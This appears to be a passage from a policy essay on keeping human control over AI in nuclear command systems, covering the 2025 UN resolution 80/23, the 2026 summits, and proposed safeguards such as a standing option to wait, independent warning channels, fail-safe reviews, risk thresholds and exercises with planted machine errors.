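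### Why the nuclear states did not support resolution 80/23

In 2025 Mexico proposed a UN resolution on AI in nuclear command (Reaching Critical Will, *First Committee Monitor, Vol. 23, No. 6*). The General Assembly's First Committee, which handles disarmament, approved it by 115 votes to 8, with 44 abstentions. The full Assembly adopted it as resolution 80/23 on 1 December 2025, by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. The United Nations lists the nine opponents as Argentina, Burundi, the Central African Republic, North Korea, France, Israel, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. China, India and Pakistan abstained, so no nuclear-armed state voted in favour.

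The UN General Assembly resolution *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025) demands "human control and oversight" over nuclear command systems, including those that use AI, until nuclear weapons no longer exist. It urges nuclear-armed states to publish policies confirming that these systems "will not autonomously initiate decisions" on nuclear use, and to voluntarily tell other governments how they carry out those policies. It also calls for common understandings and confidence-building measures.

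The resolution's demand is broader than a promise about the decision to launch because it applies to whole command systems. The preamble attributes the narrower promise, about "the decision to use nuclear weapons", to China and the United States, and the wider one, about "informing and executing" that decision, to France and Britain, although the United States had made the wider promise too. It also mentions "distortions in decision-making environments" and shorter response times, dangers that arise even when a person makes the decision. But the resolution does not define adequate control or oversight, and it is not legally binding.

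Mennesson and Harjani (2026), in *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus*, summarise the objections to the resolution. France, Britain and the United States complained that it did not reflect AI's potential benefits for nuclear command, and China's reasoning was similar. Russia thought it premature for the Assembly to discuss the subject before the nuclear states had done so among themselves. Pakistan said the resolution overlooked risks outside command systems, as well as differences in how nuclear states manage these systems and what they disclose about them.

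The complaint about benefits is correct, since the preamble mentions the opportunities of AI only for disarmament and its verification. Software that detects a faulty sensor could make a wrongful launch less likely. But the text could have mentioned such benefits and still demanded human control, so this objection better explains dislike of the text than disagreement with its central demand. Russia's objection would carry more weight if the nuclear states had been discussing the subject, but as of July 2026, the Arms Control Association found no active discussions among the major nuclear-armed states on how to put the principle into practice.

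Mennesson and Harjani suggest that these governments opposed even a non-binding text because it could create expectations about their behaviour. American remarks on a companion resolution about military AI in general fit that explanation. *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (Klare, 2025) reports that the United States had supported a similar text in 2024 but voted against the new one, saying it risked leading to a "global governance regime" with centralised control over AI. The votes do not show that these states have abandoned human control. The United States repeated its promise five months after the Assembly voted.

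Resolution 80/23 put the subject on the Assembly's agenda for the autumn of 2026. India addressed the subject in the First Committee that October, but public reporting does not make clear whether the Assembly has adopted a successor resolution. At a UN conference in early December, 75 countries committed to abolishing nuclear weapons called on the nuclear states to keep their weapons under human control, according to 95.5 WSB's *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons* (2026). ETV Bharat's *అణ్వాయుధాలు ఏఐ నియంత్రణలో వద్దు* (2026) reports that all nine nuclear-armed states boycotted the conference, so the appeal came from governments that have no launch procedures to change.

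### What the 2026 summits added

Biden and Xi's 2024 statement that humans, not AI, must make decisions about nuclear weapons was the first of its kind between their countries. Asia Financial's *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes* reported that an official Chinese summary echoed the American wording, but that it was unclear whether talks would follow.

When Xi visited the White House in September 2026, the two governments issued separate accounts. In the passages quoted by War on the Rocks, the Chinese account affirmed that "AI must be kept under human control". The American account announced a channel for communicating about incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with the next exchange due by November. Neither passage mentions nuclear command. China's sentence would cover it if "AI" means every use of AI, but it is too general to establish what a warning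 officer must do.

A communication channel could still help during a false alarm. If American software mistook a Chinese rocket for an attack, Chinese officials could explain the launch within minutes, provided the message reached the people assessing the alarm. Norway's notice of its 1995 rocket launch reached the Russian foreign ministry but not the radar crews. The article in War on the Rocks compares the new channel with Cold War arrangements such as the 1963 hotline between Washington and Moscow. It warns that governments can easily abandon voluntary measures, as Russia did in 2023 when it stopped sharing information about its armed forces under a European agreement.

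Trump, Xi and Putin met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026) has four points, none of which mentions AI. In the last one, the leaders repeated that nobody can win a nuclear war and promised "a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks". They set no date for it, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). Trump said he and Xi had agreed that guardrails for AI were good, without specifying any for nuclear weapons. It is unclear whether the exchange due by November took place, or whether nuclear command was on its agenda.

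The promised dialogue could take up AI without first settling the dispute over the number of weapons. China refuses three-way talks on reductions because its arsenal is much smaller than the American and Russian ones. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin end historic summit* (2026) reports that China has more than 600 warheads, while the United States and Russia each have more than 5,000. A rule about how officers check a warning would not require China to accept a limit on warheads.

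Arms Control Today's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) argues that cooperative agreements must turn the broad principle of human control into operational safeguards. Governments could also adopt many safeguards on their own, including ones that give a leader more time, improve the evidence, or test people and software before an alarm.

### Giving the leader time

**Less reliance on launch under attack** would remove the minutes-long deadline that makes checking a warning so difficult. A president who did not plan to fire before the silos were hit could wait for radar data, ask why analysts disagreed and, in the extreme, wait to see whether any warheads exploded. Much of the case for faster warning software would also disappear, because saving two minutes matters less when the president has hours to decide.

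To do this, commanders could practise waiting in exercises, engineers could make the missiles slower to launch, or the state could retire its silo missiles, as Blair proposed. In 2025 the UN General Assembly voted 147 to 5, with 26 abstentions, for a wider resolution that calls for keeping nuclear weapons at the "lowest possible alert levels", according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026). India has promoted a separate resolution on reducing nuclear danger since 1998 and advocates taking weapons off high alert.

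The main drawback is that a real attack might destroy missiles that could otherwise have escaped. The state would need submarines and command posts good enough to make that loss bearable. Critics can also object that if two states physically slowed their missiles and then quarrelled, each might rush to make its missiles ready before the other, and the one that finished first might be tempted to strike. This is a strong objection to relying on physical delay alone. It is weaker against changing plans and exercises, which leaves the missiles as they are but stops officers from treating a quick launch as the expected response.

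**A standing option to wait** would give the president a prepared plan for delaying a launch, listed on the same page as the attack options. The entry would state which forces are expected to survive, when the next sensors will report, how the president will stay in contact and what would justify a later launch. Weiner's survey found that more people declined to launch when the list included an option to wait. Planners could add the entry at little cost, but making sure that forces, sensors and communications perform as described might be expensive.

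An option to wait could be useful even though a president can already refuse every option, because choosing a plan that a general has prepared feels different from refusing to answer the general's question, especially when someone is counting down the minutes. An enemy who expected the president to wait might be less afraid to attack, but would still face retaliation from submarines. Successive American administrations already say they do not rely on launch under attack, and an option to wait would bring the menu into line with that policy.

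The entry should also describe the risks of waiting. Planners who understated those risks to encourage restraint would be manipulating the president's choice, as would planners who overstated them.

### Keeping the evidence independent

More time helps only if the president can learn something in that time. A second official who must agree to a launch may not help much here, since both people could be looking at the same faulty screen.

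**A warning channel free of shared software** would let officers check the main system against an independent source. In the earlier crisis example, sensors that shared software gave about 500 false double confirmations for every 980 real ones. If officers could also see the radar's own output through a separate line and display, it would be blank in nearly all of the 500 false cases. A warning that passed this check would be right more than 99% of the time, even with no improvement in either sensor.

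A separate second channel would resemble the direct links that exposed the false attack of November 1979. The military would have to pay for additional lines, displays and trained staff, and keep the channels separate even when merging them would save money. Complete independence is unrealistic because modern radars themselves contain software, but the two channels need only use different code, and preferably different engineers and training data, so that one mistake is unlikely to affect both. Saltini and Pan (2024), in *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop*, recommend the same principle, which they call "defence in depth" and which means layering safety systems that are very unlikely to fail together.

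It is harder to decide what to do when the channels disagree. If the rule is to believe the main system, the separate channel has no effect. But if any disagreement stops a launch, an enemy could prevent retaliation by jamming one channel. During a missile warning, the safest response to disagreement is to wait and investigate, which is another reason waiting has to be a good option.

**Displays that show dissent and uncertainty** would give the president some of this evidence, like the open screen in the earlier example, which listed sensor readings and disagreements separately. They could also show how the software's score would change under a different starting assumption about the enemy, so the president could see how much the score depended on a guess.

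Such a display would take longer to read and could have the opposite of its intended effect. Participants in Pogrebna and Paul's workshop thought that confidence intervals made AI output look more credible, so showing a range might increase trust in a bad estimate. A sentence such as "this satellite gave faulty readings two days ago" may work better than a wider range, because the president would know what to ask about. Designers would have to test this, since showing more uncertainty may not make the president more cautious.

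Officials might also add dissent as a formality. If every briefing included a minority view, however weak, presidents would learn to ignore it. The display should therefore show disagreements that analysts actually have and the evidence that could settle them.

### Testing people and software beforehand

**Independent fail-safe reviews** periodically examine how nuclear weapons and related systems could cause accidental, inadvertent or unauthorised use. In *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* (Nuclear Threat Initiative, September 2026), Isabelle Williams argues that these reviews must now cover AI in intelligence analysis, cyber operations, targeting and decision support, as well as in formal command systems. Williams points out that few builders of advanced AI know how nuclear operations work, and that many of the people who run or oversee nuclear forces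 know little about advanced AI. Earlier reviewers could assume that systems behaved largely as designed and that engineers could test them adequately. These assumptions may not hold for AI.

A review team would trace each piece of information in a launch briefing to its source. It could find that two seemingly separate warnings came from the same model, or that an intelligence summary had left out the reports that contradicted it. If Blair was right about the Minuteman codes, an independent review team in the 1960s might have told McNamara that his lock was not working.

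The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration* proposes that the Pentagon, Strategic Command and the agency responsible for nuclear warheads write a common method for assessing AI risks. These bodies have the necessary knowledge and access, but they also buy or use the systems, so they have reasons to judge those systems acceptable. An outside team with security clearances could use the same method and report to Congress as well as to the Pentagon.

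A complete list of weaknesses would be valuable to an enemy, which is a serious risk, so reviewers could limit access to the details and publish only a summary. Engineers may also update software many times between two reviews, and reviewers who approved last year's version would know little about this year's. The government could therefore require a new review whenever a change affects what the president or the warning teams see, and block the update until the review is finished. This would delay useful improvements, including fixes for known faults, so reviewers would need a faster procedure for urgent repairs.

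**Risk thresholds** would set a maximum probability of an accidental launch, whatever technology a state used. Saltini and Pan take the idea from civil nuclear power. In 1986 American regulators set a benchmark that a reactor should have a large release of radioactive material less than once in a million years of operation. Saltini and Pan suggest that states might agree to keep the risk of an accidental nuclear launch below 1 in 10 million per year.

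Engineers would estimate the risk with an event tree, which starts from a failure and follows what could happen next. Suppose, for illustration, that warning software invents a threat twice a year. Other systems fail to correct it 1 time in 100, and officers then fail to check the original sensor data 1 time in 20. A president who receives the resulting recommendation orders a launch 1 time in 10. The annual risk is:

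2 × 0.01 × 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.0001

The resulting risk is 1 in 10,000, a thousand times the proposed limit. The designers would have to remove the software from this task or improve the checks. Each number in the tree also has to reflect how people behave after the earlier checks have failed. If officers neglected the sensor data half the time because the other systems had already accepted the data, the risk would rise to 1 in 1,000.

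A state could not confirm from experience that it met the proposed limit, because it would need about 30 million years without an accidental launch to show with 95% confidence that its annual risk was below 1 in 10 million. The estimate would therefore depend on the tree, and nobody has good data on how often a president would accept a false recommendation. Saltini and Pan acknowledge that it is hard to account for human and organisational failures with such methods, but argue that if states found they could not estimate the risk, or could not make it acceptably low, the attempt would still have shown that promises of human control were inadequate.

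That reply works better as an argument for caution than as a basis for approving software, because a low estimate from an unreliable method could give officials unjustified confidence. Event trees are more trustworthy for comparisons, since engineers may be able to show that adding a separate radar display reduces the risk even if they cannot say how large the risk was.

A deeper disagreement is about what the threshold should protect. Saltini and Pan want a safety threshold that applies whether or not a human is in the loop, because keeping a person there does not guarantee a low risk. But a government could then claim that a fully automatic system met the threshold. Anyone who thinks a person should decide whether to use nuclear weapons would find that system unacceptable, even if it made fewer mistakes than people do. A threshold could address the concern about accidents, but keeping the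 decision with a person would require a separate rule.

**Exercises with planted machine errors** would provide some of the missing data on how often warning teams catch wrong software assessments or reject correct ones. The Federation of American Scientists recommends testing AI with operators who are "tired, distracted, or under pressure" and simulating attacks on the software. Teams that perform well in calm conditions may do worse after a night of alarms.

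The exercises would have to be frequent, because a team that caught all 20 planted errors could still have a true failure rate of up to about 14%, at the 95% confidence level. Officers who learned to spot one kind of invented missile might miss a false report about an enemy's intentions, so the organisers would also need to vary the errors.

Planting false warnings in a live nuclear command system is dangerous, as the simulated attack of November 1979 showed. The exercises would therefore need computers and communication lines that are not connected to it. This would make them less realistic, but the risk of a test warning reaching the live system is too great to accept.

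Officers might also become too suspicious of the software. If a third of the assessments in exercises were wrong, they might reject those of a real system that was wrong far less often. Counting the rejection of a correct assessment as a mistake, as well as the acceptance of a wrong one, would reduce this problem. Organisers could also tell participants how the error rate in the exercise compares with the best estimate for the real system. They should avoid punishing people who question a correct assessment for good reasons, or officers would learn that agreeing with the software is safest for their careers.

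### What a rival could check

A safeguard can improve a leader's control even if nobody abroad can confirm it exists. Verification matters when one government wants to rely on another's promise, for instance before giving up its own automated system. The table relates each proposal to the four conditions for effective oversight and gives an estimate of what a rival could learn about it.

| Safeguard | Conditions it serves | What a rival could verify |
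|---|---|---|
| Less reliance on launch under attack | Self-control and epistemic access, because there is time to wait for evidence | The number of silos and some physical changes to missiles, but not plans or exercises |
| Standing option to wait | Causal power and self-control | A published rule, but not the pages in the president's satchel |
| Separate warning channel | Epistemic access | Very little without access to secret networks |
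| Displays of dissent and uncertainty | Epistemic access, and fitting intentions if recorded doubts make refusal easier to defend | Almost nothing about the display used in a crisis |
| Independent fail-safe reviews | Epistemic access, and causal power if reviewers find a cancellation procedure that does not work | That a review took place, and whatever the summary discloses |
| Risk thresholds | None directly, since software could meet a threshold without a person | The published method, but not the secret figures used in it |
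| Planted machine errors | Epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions | Some of it, if foreign observers attend or the state publishes results |

Changes to missiles are the easiest to verify because satellites can photograph silos, and inspectors can see whether a missile has a warhead. Software has no comparable outward sign, so a government could show foreign visitors one program and use another, or install an automatic mode after they left. Saltini and Pan say there is no simple way to verify promises of human control, which is partly why they prefer broad safety goals to detailed rules. But a rival could not verify a claimed risk of 1 in 10 million either without inspecting the systems and the data behind the estimate.

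States could exchange more information without opening their command systems to each other. They could describe how they conduct fail-safe reviews, or hold joint exercises on mock software. An American officer who watched Chinese officers question a false warning would learn how they had trained, though not which software they would use in a real crisis. Even this limited knowledge might make each side less inclined to assume the worst about the other's machines.

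The difficulty of verification is a weaker reason to delay improving warning displays, reviews and exercises than to delay a treaty reducing weapons. A state that secretly kept extra warheads might gain an advantage over one that had given them up, but a state that secretly kept worse warning displays would mainly increase its own chance of starting a nuclear war by mistake. Its rival would not become safer by keeping bad displays too, so each government has reason to make these improvements now. A government may reasonably want proof before it slows or retires missiles, because those steps can change what an enemy expects to gain from an attack.
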